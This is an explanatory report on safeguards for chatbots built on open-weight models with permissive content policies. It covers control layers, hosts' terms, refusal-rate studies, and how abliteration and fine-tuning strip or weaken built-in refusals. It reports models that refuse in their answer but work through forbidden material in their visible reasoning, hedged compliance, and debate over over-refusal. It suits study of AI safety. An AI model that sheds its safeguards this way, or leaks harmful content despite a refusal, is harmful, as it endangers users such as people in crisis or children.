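# Release safeguards for chatbots built on open-weight models with permissive content policies

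## What is a chatbot built on an open-weight model, and who controls its parts?

A chatbot built on an open-weight model is a conversational product whose underlying language model anyone can download, run and alter. By contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on their own servers, and users reach them only through an app or a programming interface. OpenAI has also published models for download, as have Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and other firms and hobbyists turn these into general assistants, role-play partners and coding tools. Some operators adopt a permissive content policy, meaning written rules that allow material the large commercial assistants usually refuse, such as explicit role-play, but still prohibit some things.

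Chatbots built on open-weight models can be close in quality to those built on closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones as of September 2026, although the largest open models need much more computing power than a home computer has.

### The parts

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model can predict text well. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials. Anyone who has the weights and the hardware to run them can run the model. The weights are stored in ordinary files. For example, Dolphin, a group that modifies open models, offers a model with 24 billion parameters on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub (a site that stores model files for download).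 The files total 47.2 gigabytes, or about two bytes per parameter, and their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and change them, including commercially.

A developer can have a model's weights without knowing how they were produced. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of how the training data was put together that the standard definition of open source requires. A developer who uses such a model has to learn how it behaves largely by testing it.

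Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data, which changes its weights. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight less precisely. Compressed copies are often smaller or faster than the original, which may make them easier to run and share (*Learning From the Best*, 2026). Both operations produce derivatives, which accumulate quickly. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which descended from which. One IBM model had 146 derivatives over several generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's original, five of them fine-tuned and thirteen compressed, and the other 128 descended from two of the fine-tuned versions. A developer choosing a model from a hub may well be choosing a derivative of a derivative, which the original maker never tested. About a third of the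 models also had no model card, the document meant to describe a model's uses and risks.

Three further parts govern what the chatbot will and won't produce.

Built-in refusals are a tendency, trained into a model's weights, to decline harmful requests. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models for paying customers, explains in *Can safety filters or content restrictions be disabled on text generation models?* that these refusals are "core behaviors of the model, not external filters", that customers cannot turn them off with a setting, and that the company adds no filter of its own. A customer who can only send requests cannot remove the refusals, but someone who has the model's files can do so by changing the weights. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose refusals people had removed with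 a single technique.

A system prompt is text that an operator places before the user's message to set the chatbot's role, tone and rules. It does not change the model's weights, and works only because the model processes it along with the conversation. It can loosen restrictions on the chatbot as well as tighten them. Venice, a company with a permissive policy that offers a chat app and an API, says in its documentation, *Introduction*, that its default system prompts are meant to keep answers uncensored.

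A guard model is a separate classifier that checks a message or a reply against a policy. Meta's Llama Guard 4 is a typical example. According to NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b*, it labels a prompt or response safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, lists the categories violated. What happens next depends on the surrounding software, which an operator can set to block the message, show a warning, or only record the result.

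### The path of one message

Up to six parties are involved in a hosted chatbot. The maker trains the original model, and a modifier may fine-tune or compress it. A hub stores the model files, a host runs them on its servers, a developer builds the product, and the user writes the prompts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model maker Z.AI, draws on a similar division and stresses that each party has different means of control.

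One company can fill several of these roles. The French lab Mistral made a 24-billion-parameter model. Dolphin fine-tuned it in collaboration with Venice and put the result on Hugging Face, then trained that version further for role-play. According to Dolphin's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF*, the role-play model became the default for all Venice users, and Dolphin also published it as compressed files. Venice was thus host, developer and partner in the modification. A different host sells access to the earlier version, as Featherless' *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition* (2025) shows.

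Suppose someone sends a message to a role-play app of this kind, and suppose the operator has installed every safeguard on offer.

**Account and age check.** The app's developer decides whether users must log in or pass an age check before any text reaches the model. The age check can be anything from a ticked box to an identity check. If the developer rents the model from a separate host, the host can also require the developer to identify themselves, but not all hosts do. Venice, for example, accepts payment per request from a cryptocurrency wallet, with no account. A host that can identify only a wallet can't check users' ages, so that is left to the app's developer. The maker, the modifier and the hub have no role in these checks.

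An **input filter** is a guard model that examines the user's message. Either the host or the developer can set it up, and on several services it runs only if the developer requests it. Together AI's *Filter responses of any model with Llama Guard* (2023) announced a check that customers could apply to any of more than 100 hosted open models by adding one parameter to the request. Without that parameter, the check does not run. Meta's *Moderations* describes a separate service to which a developer can choose to send user messages and model replies for classification.

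The **system prompt** contains the operator's instructions, which the software joins to the user's message. When the host and developer are different companies, each may supply its own instructions. Venice, for example, appends the developer's prompt to its own by default, but a single setting removes Venice's prompt. Users of a finished app normally control neither prompt.

**Model.** The model generates a reply, and its built-in refusals operate only at this step. The maker put them in, and the modifier may have weakened them. The host decides which versions to load, and the developer picks one from the host's list. The host may also alter the weights slightly, as Featherless does by serving its copy in an eight-bit compressed form. Nobody changes anything at this step once the message has been sent.

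A guard model can serve as an **output filter**, checking the reply before the user sees it. This matters because an innocent-looking request sometimes produces forbidden material. Whoever controls the input filter also controls the output filter. Venice's interface can flag generated content that breaks the company's policies, and Venice lists "optional content filtering" among its differences from OpenAI.

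**Log.** Finally, the host, the developer or both may store the exchange. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists logging among the main steps a deployer can take when it identifies a risk, along with filtering content, flagging abnormal activity and shutting a system down. A host can also promise zero retention, so it has no prompts or replies to review later. The model's maker usually has no log either way. OpenAI says it receives none of the data users send to its open-weight gpt-oss models on their own infrastructure unless they choose to share it.

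Of these six steps the maker shaped one, and finished doing so before the user arrived. OpenAI acknowledges as much in its *gpt-oss model card*. It chose the term "model card" over "system card", the name it uses for documents about its own products, because other people would build the systems. It also warned that some developers would have to add safeguards of their own to match the protections in OpenAI's hosted services. This seems to me the wrong place to look for negligence

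 — that last sentence is a slip, an unsupported first-person aside, and should be deleted; the paragraph ends at "hosted services".

### The same weights, offered three ways

A developer or host can offer the same weights as a consumer app, a paid API, or a downloadable file. In July 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI planned to offer Kimi K3 in all three ways. It already sold subscriptions and API access, and said it would also publish the weights.

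In a consumer app, the operator sets up every step between the user's message and the reply, and the user can switch off only what the settings menu allows. Access through a programming interface (API) is sold mainly to developers, and many safeguards are optional for the customer. A person who buys API access for private use is both the developer and the user.

A user who runs the model file on their own computer also takes over the host's role. The model runs without an internet connection, and any guard model is there because the user installed it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external tools trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. Hardware is the main limit on which models a user can run this way. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home machine, whereas Meta's Muse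 Glimmer runs on a Mac or a PC with a single graphics card, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026).

The table shows what each arrangement permits, though individual services differ. "Switching off" means using a setting or removing a component, not tricking a safeguard that is still running.

| Safeguard | Who controls it | Consumer app | Paid programming interface | File on own computer |
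|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and age check | Developer, host | Possible; user cannot switch it off | Host may identify the customer; customer decides on checks for its own users | None |
| Input and output filters | Developer, host | Possible; user can switch off only if a setting allows | Often optional; customer can leave them out | Only if the user installs them; can switch off |
| System prompt | Developer, host | Operator writes it; user normally cannot remove it | Customer writes it; can sometimes drop the host's | User writes or deletes it |
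| Built-in refusals | Maker, modifier | Depend on the model; user cannot switch them off | Depend on the model; customer can choose another | Depend on the file; user can alter it or download a derivative |
| Log and suspension | Host, developer | Possible; user cannot switch them off | Possible; customer may keep its own log | None outside the user's machine |

### What a host can change and nobody can recall

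The last column differs from the others because a company cannot regain control of a copy once someone has downloaded it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a company can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The company can do none of these things with a downloaded copy.

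Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but only people who chose to install it would get the correction. A hub can delete the model's files, which deters casual users but does not remove existing copies.

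The model's maker can still set licence terms, but these are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models despite an explicit prohibition. Laufer and colleagues found that derivative models also tend to move from restrictive licences towards permissive ones, sometimes departing from the terms of the model they came from.

The company that hosts a chatbot can still control it. Venice can change its filters, replace its default model or close its service, just as OpenAI can with ChatGPT, and the change affects every customer. But a customer who dislikes the change can use the same Dolphin weights through Featherless, or download them from Hugging Face and run them at home.

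## What do permissive content policies allow, and what do they still forbid?

Two companies can set very different rules for nearly the same weights. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from using the company's own products for medical diagnoses, legal counsel or investment advice without proper qualifications. Mistral can close the accounts of people who break the rules, or report them to the authorities. Venice, whose default model is a derivative of a Mistral model, tells users that it doesn't censor responses.

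Operators that call their models uncensored still prohibit some things, but they scatter the prohibitions across terms of service, help pages, product documentation and remarks to journalists. These sources differ in authority. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) contrasts acceptable use policies with model cards, which may list uses the maker considers out of scope but are not legally binding.

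### The terms compared

Together AI and Fireworks AI do not market themselves as uncensored. Together AI's terms of May 2026 ban material that is libellous, obscene, pornographic or harmful to minors, and anything that encourages a crime. A developer who runs an explicit role-play app on the company's servers therefore breaks the contract, even if the model readily produces such content. The terms also forbid customers from sending the company "financial or medical information of any nature". Read literally, that rules out a health chatbot whose users describe their symptoms, unless the developer negotiates a separate agreement. A model's own licence overrides the terms where the two conflict, but a licence that doesn't mention pornography presumably creates no conflict, so the ban would still apply.

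Fireworks uses broader wording. ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy*, an entry in an independent archive of companies' terms, reproduces the clause as it stood in April 2026. The clause forbids unlawful use, promoting hatred, violence or harm against any person or group, and whatever Fireworks considers "harmful or objectionable". A developer can't tell from this wording whether a violent novel or an erotic scene is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas' *Fireworks AI Terms of Service*, a machine-written summary of the July 2026 version, the company may also close an account with or without cause.

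These bans are mostly contractual, since neither host filters content by default. A developer could probably break either company's rules for some time before anyone noticed.

The table compares these two hosts with Venice and Abliteration.ai, a start-up that sells access to models without built-in refusals. Venice's minimum age comes from *Is Venice AI Safe?*, a guide by AirDroid, which sells parental-control software. Abliteration's limits on self-harm and child sexual abuse come from a spokesperson's statement in Wright (2026), *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The rest of those two columns draws on help and product pages, so "not specified" doesn't mean the company permits the material.

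| Subject | Venice | Abliteration.ai | Together AI | Fireworks AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit sexual text | Allows it | Advertises no content restrictions; customer can block it | Bans obscenity and pornography | No specific rule; could count as "objectionable" |
| Violence in fiction | Depends on the model | Allows it and advertises this to publishers | No specific rule | Bans promoting violence; doesn't mention fiction |
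| Self-harm | Depends on the model | Says its models won't write about it | No specific rule | Bans promoting harm to any person |
| Weapons and drugs | Depends on the model | Not specified; customer can block "illicit" content | Bans encouraging crime | Bans unlawful use |
| Hacking | Depends on the model | Allows authorised testing only | Bans encouraging crime | Bans unlawful use |
| Sexual content involving minors | Not specified | Says its models won't write it | Falls under several bans, including pornography | Bans unlawful use |
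| Minimum age | 13 | Not specified | 13, or the local age of digital consent if higher | 18 in most countries; younger only with a supervising parent |
| Who enforces | Maker, through built-in refusals; user, through settings | Company can suspend accounts; customer writes any filter rules | Company can monitor and suspend | Company, at its own discretion |

The general hosts are stricter on sexual material than the two permissive operators. Abliteration is more specific about hacking than either of them. Its product page *Developer-Controlled Security AI* requires explicit written authorisation for any system a customer tests, and the company says it investigates abuse. It also promises zero retention, which must limit what it can investigate.

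### Venice and its refusal rate

Venice and Dolphin set out to make the Venice Edition "the most uncensored version of Mistral 24B", according to *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?*, a copy of the model's description from FriendliAI, which hosts the model. Venice also offers other models and tells users that each one keeps the rules its publisher trained into it, so what users can get depends a good deal on which model they pick.

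The best-known number about the Venice Edition is a refusal rate of 2.2%, from OpenRouter's announcement *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* (2025). OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to many hosts. The announcement compares this rate with 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

A refusal rate is the share of test requests that a model declines. The announcement reports a rate of 2.2% but doesn't describe the requests, so readers can't tell whether the result is good. It would be good if all the requests were harmless, but it would alarm a safety researcher if they were all harmful, because the model would have complied with 97.8% of them. The announcement also doesn't give the version of Claude or explain what counted as a refusal.

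The number of requests is also missing. All three percentages fit a test of 45 requests, with 1, 32 and 29 refusals, and this is the smallest test that could produce 2.2%. Larger tests would also fit. If there were only 45 requests, four more refusals would have raised Venice's rate to 11%. A Featherless model page (2025) reports a separate test in which the same model refused 10 out of 100 requests. The two results may differ because the requests were different, or just by chance. Either way, the model rarely refuses, but the decimal place in 2.2% is unreliable.

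Dolphin's card for the later role-play version tells developers to write a system prompt, because the model otherwise falls back on default behaviour that may not suit them. The card also includes a prompt that the group used to make the model as uncensored as possible. A test with such a prompt could well produce a lower refusal rate than one without it.

The figure also doesn't cover what happens after the model agrees to answer, so a model that confidently invents a drug dose still counts as not refusing. It doesn't cover the settings in Venice's app either, which matter more to a parent than the model's test score.

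Venice has two such settings. Paying users can switch off the first, the Mature Filter, in their preferences, according to Venice's *How do I disable the Mature Filter?* The second, Safe Venice, is a parental control that hides characters classed as adult and screens image generation for adult content. In February 2025, Venice began letting paying users switch it on for a whole account and lock it with a four-digit PIN (Venice, 2025).

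Safe Venice seems to do less for text. A user on Venice's feedback site wrote that the mode covers only images and asked the company to extend it to the chatbot's inputs and outputs. The site lists the request as "backlog". One commenter objected that Venice would have to read every prompt to do this, which would undermine its privacy promise.

A parent's PIN also protects only the account it is set on, so it doesn't restrict a thirteen-year-old who opens the site in another browser without logging in to that account. AirDroid's reviewer used Venice with and without signing up and never encountered an age check. AirDroid sells parental controls and has a reason to stress such gaps, but anyone can easily confirm this one.

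### Abliteration.ai sells the rules separately

Venice mostly serves people who want to chat, while Abliteration, founded in Palo Alto in 2025, sells mainly to developers. On 31 August 2026, Abliteration launched a derivative of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released earlier that month. Abliteration removed the mechanism that makes GLM-5.3 refuse requests. It says that it changed nothing else and that the model therefore reasons and writes code as well as before. It advertises the derivative for offensive security work, attack simulation and testing AI agents, as Wright reports.

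The company's sales page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, offers models "without content restrictions" from $10 a month. This is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement that the models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. That statement is a claim about how the models behave, which outsiders could test, rather than a rule that customers agree to follow.

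A customer who wants more limits can buy them. Abliteration's documentation, *Policy Gateway*, describes a paid add-on that sits between the customer's application and the model and checks every request and response. The customer writes the policy, using four kinds of rule:

- A list of required terms. The gateway refuses any message that contains none of them.
- A list of forbidden terms, any of which triggers an action the customer has chosen.
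- Content categories from OpenAI's moderation service: harassment, hate, sexual content, illicit activity and child safety.
- Removal of personal data from a message before it reaches the model.

The gateway then allows the request, rewrites it, replaces the output with a short summary, sends the case to a human reviewer, or refuses. So a publisher could permit murder scenes and block sexual ones, while a security firm could do the reverse. The documented categories do not include violence or self-harm, so a customer worried about those would have to rely on word lists or the model.

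A customer can buy the gateway without having it block anything. In "shadow" mode, it evaluates and logs every request but never intervenes, so the customer can see what a rule would have caught before enforcing it. A customer can also apply a policy to only a percentage of requests, or have it suspend itself when it refuses unusually often. Suspension protects the product from a badly written rule but leaves the product unfiltered for a while. An auditor assessing a chatbot's safeguards should therefore ask which mode the policy is in, as well as what rules it contains.

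Abliteration's main selling point is the absence of other firms' restrictions, but it keeps one check, on images. According to *LLM image moderation API*, it sends every image that a customer uploads to OpenAI's moderation service and rejects those that fail.

### Who uses these models

OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025), its page for the Venice Edition, gives some indication of demand by ranking the public apps that send the model the most tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word). SillyTavern, a chat interface popular for character role-play, is third with 433 million tokens. The second app has 449 million, the fourth 372 million and the fifth 287 million.

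Role-play is one of the model's main uses on OpenRouter, but the ranking doesn't give its share of all traffic. Token counts also exaggerate long conversations, because chat software usually resends earlier messages with each new one. SillyTavern's traffic would have cost only between $87 and $390 at the listed prices of $0.20 per million tokens sent and $0.90 per million received. The ranking also leaves out people who chat in Venice's own app or run the model at home.

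The evidence of demand for permissive models in security and scientific work is mostly complaints. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers objected that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology, and Wright thinks Abliteration is trying to attract developers who have this complaint. The complaints show that some people want a less cautious model, but not how many would pay for one that never refuses.

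### Arguments for and against

Eric Hartford, who created Dolphin, defended uncensored models in 2023 on the grounds of ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compared a model to a toaster, a car and a knife, which their owners can use as they like. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* quotes this but also reports a more moderate position. Hartford told the outlet that he does not oppose alignment, by which he meant training a model to follow particular values, but thinks that service providers should choose the values. A Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could then each have a chatbot that suited them.

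These two arguments support different conclusions. The first is strongest for an adult running a model at home, and much weaker for a company that runs a model on its own servers for strangers, some of them children. The second supports having a choice of rules, and a Catholic charity would presumably want more restrictions than ChatGPT has on some subjects. But it gives no reason for a provider to add none.

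A 404 Media reporter ran a small Dolphin model locally, with no service provider to add safeguards, and asked about suicide methods. The model first gave a warning and a hotline number, then supplied methods when the reporter insisted. ChatGPT declined. The models in this test are now very old, so the results are weak evidence of how today's derivatives behave, but the gap in responsibility remains. If the modifier leaves safety to the provider and the provider leaves it to the customer, a person in crisis may reach a model without safeguards for that situation.

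Some developers also choose permissive policies because they dislike a single company's values. Hartford thought ChatGPT reflected American popular culture and law, with a liberal and progressive bias. Venice accuses centralised AI companies of adding censorship and bias, and says it won't alter answers at the request of politicians or governments.

This argument has some merit, because a handful of companies do decide what hundreds of millions of people can ask a chatbot. But removing refusals does not make a model neutral, because the views in its answers come from its training and remain after the refusals are gone. When 404 Media asked two of Hartford's uncensored models about race and IQ, one response described "some evidence" for a difference and the other called the claim scientifically unsupported. Venice can truthfully say that it adds no bias of its own, but it still passes on the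 bias of each model's maker.

Over-refusal is the most practical complaint. Abliteration's *AI for creative and publishing teams without overcautious filters* argues that publishers and studios need models that can handle conflict, violence and intimacy. *Prompt Refusal Rates By Model, Violent Material Prompts Only* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that models largely refused to satirise or justify violence, whether the test assumed permissive or restrictive speech rules. A request to justify violence may deserve refusal, but there is a much better case for answering a request for satire. A model that refuses the same requests under permissive and restrictive laws is probably refusing some lawful speech.

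Wright calls it reckless to answer excessive refusals by removing safeguards altogether. The obvious alternative is to make refusals more accurate. A novelist or a penetration tester using a closed model has to wait for its maker to do that, but an operator with an open-weight model could remove the built-in refusals and then block a short list of things it wants to prohibit. Abliteration's gateway makes roughly this possible. The objection is then to selling a model with its refusals removed without requiring the operator to block anything.

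Abliteration's co-founder, Devon, wants security defenders to "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. But Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, likens models of this kind to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. The same report notes that Abliteration has not yet introduced robust identity checks. Its rule about written authorisation therefore depends heavily on customers' honesty, though the customers most likely to cause harm are also the most likely to lie.

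Hartford answered such worries by saying that the information is already in the base model, so an uncensored version adds no new knowledge. That is broadly right, but an uncensored version also keeps the base model's abilities. Abliteration advertises that GLM-5.3's abilities survive intact, and those abilities worry Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called it alarming that American companies sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

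Abliteration probably changes little for skilled attackers because, as a defender of the service could point out, GLM-5.3's weights are public and these attackers can remove the refusals themselves. It matters more for people who lack that skill, or the hardware to run a large model, and can now rent one for the price of a streaming subscription. The main question is how much harm they would do with it, and neither Devon's hopes nor Yoon's prediction answers that.

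Mainstream chatbots can also be used for harm. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reports that people have used popular chatbots with guardrails to plan mass violence and generate deepfake child sexual abuse material. These cases weaken any claim that built-in refusals are sufficient, but they do not show that refusals are useless, because the cases that reach the news are the ones where refusals failed.

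## What happens to a model's own refusals when it is modified?

A developer who builds on an unmodified open-weight model inherits the refusals its maker trained into the weights. Recent models differ in how often they refuse, and the same model's refusal rate can vary widely from one test to another.

### Unmodified models

Ubicloud, a cloud company that hosts open-weight models, paid the firm Superagent.sh to compare three of them with Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) averaged results from two public sets of harmful requests into a score out of 100, where higher means safer. Claude scored 98.5, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 98.1, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 98.0, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 84.4.

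DeepSeek lost nearly all of those points on HarmBench, where it scored 70.5. To reach that average, it must have scored about 98 on the other set, StrongREJECT. A developer who ran only StrongREJECT would have thought DeepSeek was as cautious as Claude.

High scores on public sets are also hard to interpret because makers can train their models on the same requests. Superagent therefore added a second test, in which an automated attacker adapted its requests to each model. The attacker succeeded much more often against all three open-weight models than against Claude. Sometimes a model refused in its answer but had worked through the forbidden material in its visible reasoning, so an app that displays or stores the reasoning would still expose the material. The direction of the gap between Claude and the open-weight models is more certain than its size, because the second test used few attempts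 per model and Ubicloud's write-up goes on to recommend an extra layer of guardrails.

In the first test, Kimi's host blocked three requests before they reached the model, and the testers left them out of the score. That was the right choice for anyone planning to download Kimi, because the downloaded weights don't include the host's filter.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, found far fewer refusals in a self-funded test. Its director, Adam Hadley, reported the results in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). The organisation sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Only 57% were full refusals, even though the test used no follow-up questions and did not try to trick the models.

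Another 15% were hedged compliance, which Hadley defines as a response that "opens with a refusal but then supplies the full content anyway". A program that only looks for refusal phrases at the start of a reply would count these as refusals and report a refusal rate of 72%.

Two of the 27 were uncensored models, which the organisation included as a worst case. Without them, the rate of full refusals would be about 61%, assuming every model received the same number of requests. This is still far below what Superagent's first test would suggest, and the choice of requests probably explains much of the difference. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with about two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Hadley suspects that makers prepared their models for the questions they expected. Public benchmarks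 presumably contain many of the same questions.

Models also complied more often when users claimed to be researchers. They complied with 42% of those requests, compared with 17% when users asked for the same thing but stated a harmful purpose. Developers of security chatbots may use system prompts that tell the model its users are professionals. The pilot didn't test such prompts, but they could plausibly weaken refusals in the same way.

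The pilot covered only 26 of the organisation's 152 listed kinds of misuse, and each model gave about 90 responses, so small differences between models mean little. The broad ranking is more useful, and it placed Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, as the safest. A developer who wants strong built-in refusals can therefore find them in an open-weight model, though modifying the model may weaken them.

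### Deliberately uncensored models

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) measured the effect of deliberate modification. He searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened their safeguards. By September 2025 he had found 8,608 repositories, each containing one model or occasionally several.

That number is only a rough guide. The search terms included "roleplay", so the results probably contain some role-play models whose refusals nobody had modified. The count also included compressed copies as separate models, whereas 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models between January 2024 and March 2026.

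The 8,608 repositories had about 43 million recorded downloads in total, only slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular unmodified model, had alone. Models from twenty accounts made up 86% of these downloads. Most of those accounts seem to belong to individuals or small teams, so a developer who picks a popular uncensored model may well be relying on a hobbyist's work.

Sokhansanj then tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 requests. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0%.

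About a dozen of the requests were general. They asked for stereotypes, misinformation, or instructions for crime or self-harm, or were simple attempts to talk the model out of its rules. Another 14 concerned conduct that EU law restricts, such as discriminatory scoring systems and manipulative app design. Nearly half concerned subjects covered by Chinese rules, from bank fraud to political dissent.

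The 80% therefore does not measure how often these models assist with serious crime. One request, for example, asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which most operators outside China would want their chatbots to write. The gap between modified and unmodified models was wider than average on the general requests for harmful instructions, though there were only three of these. Unmodified models almost never complied with them, while modified ones complied more than 75% of the time. Compliance rose least on requests that invited bias.

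Sokhansanj also counted vague answers as compliance if they technically met the request, though some of them would have been of little use.

Sokhansanj chose GPT-5 to grade the responses after comparing five models' grades with his own on 300 responses. GPT-5's grades for whether a response was compliant matched his 99.7% of the time, while Llama 3.3's matched only 68.3%. The preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* gave compliance rates of 18.8% for unmodified models and 74.1% for modified ones. It used a grader that matched Sokhansanj's grades 89% of the time, which may explain why its rates differ from the journal article's. The journal published a two-page notice on the article in January 2026, which is worth checking for anyone who needs the exact figures.

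Most of the 20 modified models also had no exact original among the five unmodified ones, so the gap between the averages is not a before-and-after measurement. One unmodified model, a small DeepSeek derivative, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. The selection favoured larger and more recent models that people could run on their own hardware, and all are now more than a year old. Even so, these problems are very unlikely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points.

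Individual models varied a good deal around these averages. The modified models still failed to comply with a fifth of the requests, so a model labeled "uncensored" may not answer. Size was a poor guide to compliance, since a model with about 14 billion parameters ranked sixth. The most compliant model complied with almost everything. Its creator had merged several models to make it, one of which refused more often when Sokhansanj tested it separately. Developers therefore can't infer how often a merged model will refuse from how often its component models do.

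The two uncensored models in Hadley's pilot complied with 89% and 100% of requests. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI modified all 21 leading open-weight models it tested so that they bypassed their safeguards, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

Very large models are harder to modify, but CTC Sentinel reports that researchers have removed refusals even from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Hadley wants makers to try removing their own models' refusals before release and publish the results. He knows of no major open-weight release whose maker has done this, so developers have to rely on tests by outsiders such as the Waterloo team.

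### Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident

Refusals can also weaken when nobody is trying to remove them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now long out of date. They fine-tuned both models on widely used collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. Then they sent each model 330 requests that the makers' policies prohibited, 30 in each of 11 categories, and had GPT-4 rate how harmful the replies were.

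Both models gave more harmful replies after this ordinary fine-tuning. Deliberately training them on harmful examples had a larger effect and removed most of their refusals.

Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations. New training may overwrite some of what a model learned earlier, including when to refuse. Alternatively, training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. If every example shows the model doing as the user asks, it may learn to comply more generally.

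A third experiment fits the second explanation. The researchers wrote a few examples that contained nothing harmful but taught a model to put obedience first. After training on them, both models complied with almost any harmful request. So training data can pass a line-by-line check for harmful content and still weaken a model's refusals. This is especially relevant to developers of role-play chatbots, who may want a character that goes along with whatever the user proposes.

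Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model as a study aid for high school students. The company trusts the original model's refusals and doesn't test them again, so students may be the first to find out if the fine-tuning has weakened them.

Later work suggests that the damage can extend beyond refusals. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, cites a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more broadly. A developer can't predict from this study or the 2023 one how much damage a particular set of training data would do to a current model. The amount probably depends on both the model and the data, and the only way to find out is to test the model before and after fine-tuning.

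A developer who builds on a derivative model without fine-tuning it can still have this problem, because the model carries the effects of every earlier round of training, whether or not anyone measured them.

### Removing refusals can change other behaviour

Companies that sell uncensored models often promise that they have changed only the models' refusals. Abliteration makes this promise about its version of GLM-5.3. The company is named after abliteration, a technique that edits a model's weights to suppress refusals. Fafuła, an independent researcher, tested whether the technique has side effects.

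He compared the official versions of two models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, with abliterated copies made by the same modifier. Each of the four versions received the same weekly briefings on 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange for 18 weeks, and had to predict whether each company's shares would rise or fall over the coming weeks. Each version made every prediction five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions.

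The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the official version (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). Chance is an unlikely explanation for these differences, and Fafuła had registered his prediction that the modified models would be more optimistic before collecting the data. The official versions never refused the task, so a technique that affected only refusals should not have changed the results.

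Other effects were less uniform. The abliterated Qwen's stated confidence rose by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the abliterated Gemma's fell by 0.008. Both abliterated versions used fewer words of doubt when criticising their own decisions, although Fafuła settled on his list of such words only after the data had been collected. The original Qwen chose the shortest time horizon, one week, in about 95% of its decisions, and the abliterated version did so in about 55%.

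The extra optimism didn't make either model better at picking shares. The abliterated Gemma gained an average of 0.57% on the largest companies in weeks when the market rose and lost 0.61% in weeks when it fell. The original roughly broke even in both. Someone who tried the abliterated version only in a rising market might have concluded that the modification had improved it.

Two model families, one modifier and one task are a narrow basis for general conclusions, and predicting share prices is very different from talking to someone about their health. But a chatbot that became more optimistic and expressed less doubt could harm people asking about symptoms or savings, and a test of refusals wouldn't detect the change. The confidence results also suggest that what holds for one model family may not hold for another.

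Fafuła found a different kind of fault by accident. The abliterated copy of Gemma included an outdated template, the file that arranges the system prompt and the user's messages into the text the model processes. The template garbled the system prompt, so Fafuła threw out the results and repeated the run with the official one. A developer who didn't notice the fault could write careful content rules that reach the model garbled.

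### What to retest after a change

A developer should repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning or merging a model, removing its refusals, switching to another copy of it, or compressing it. In a pilot, Fafuła compared two versions compressed with different tools, and his main finding turned out to be an artefact of that difference.

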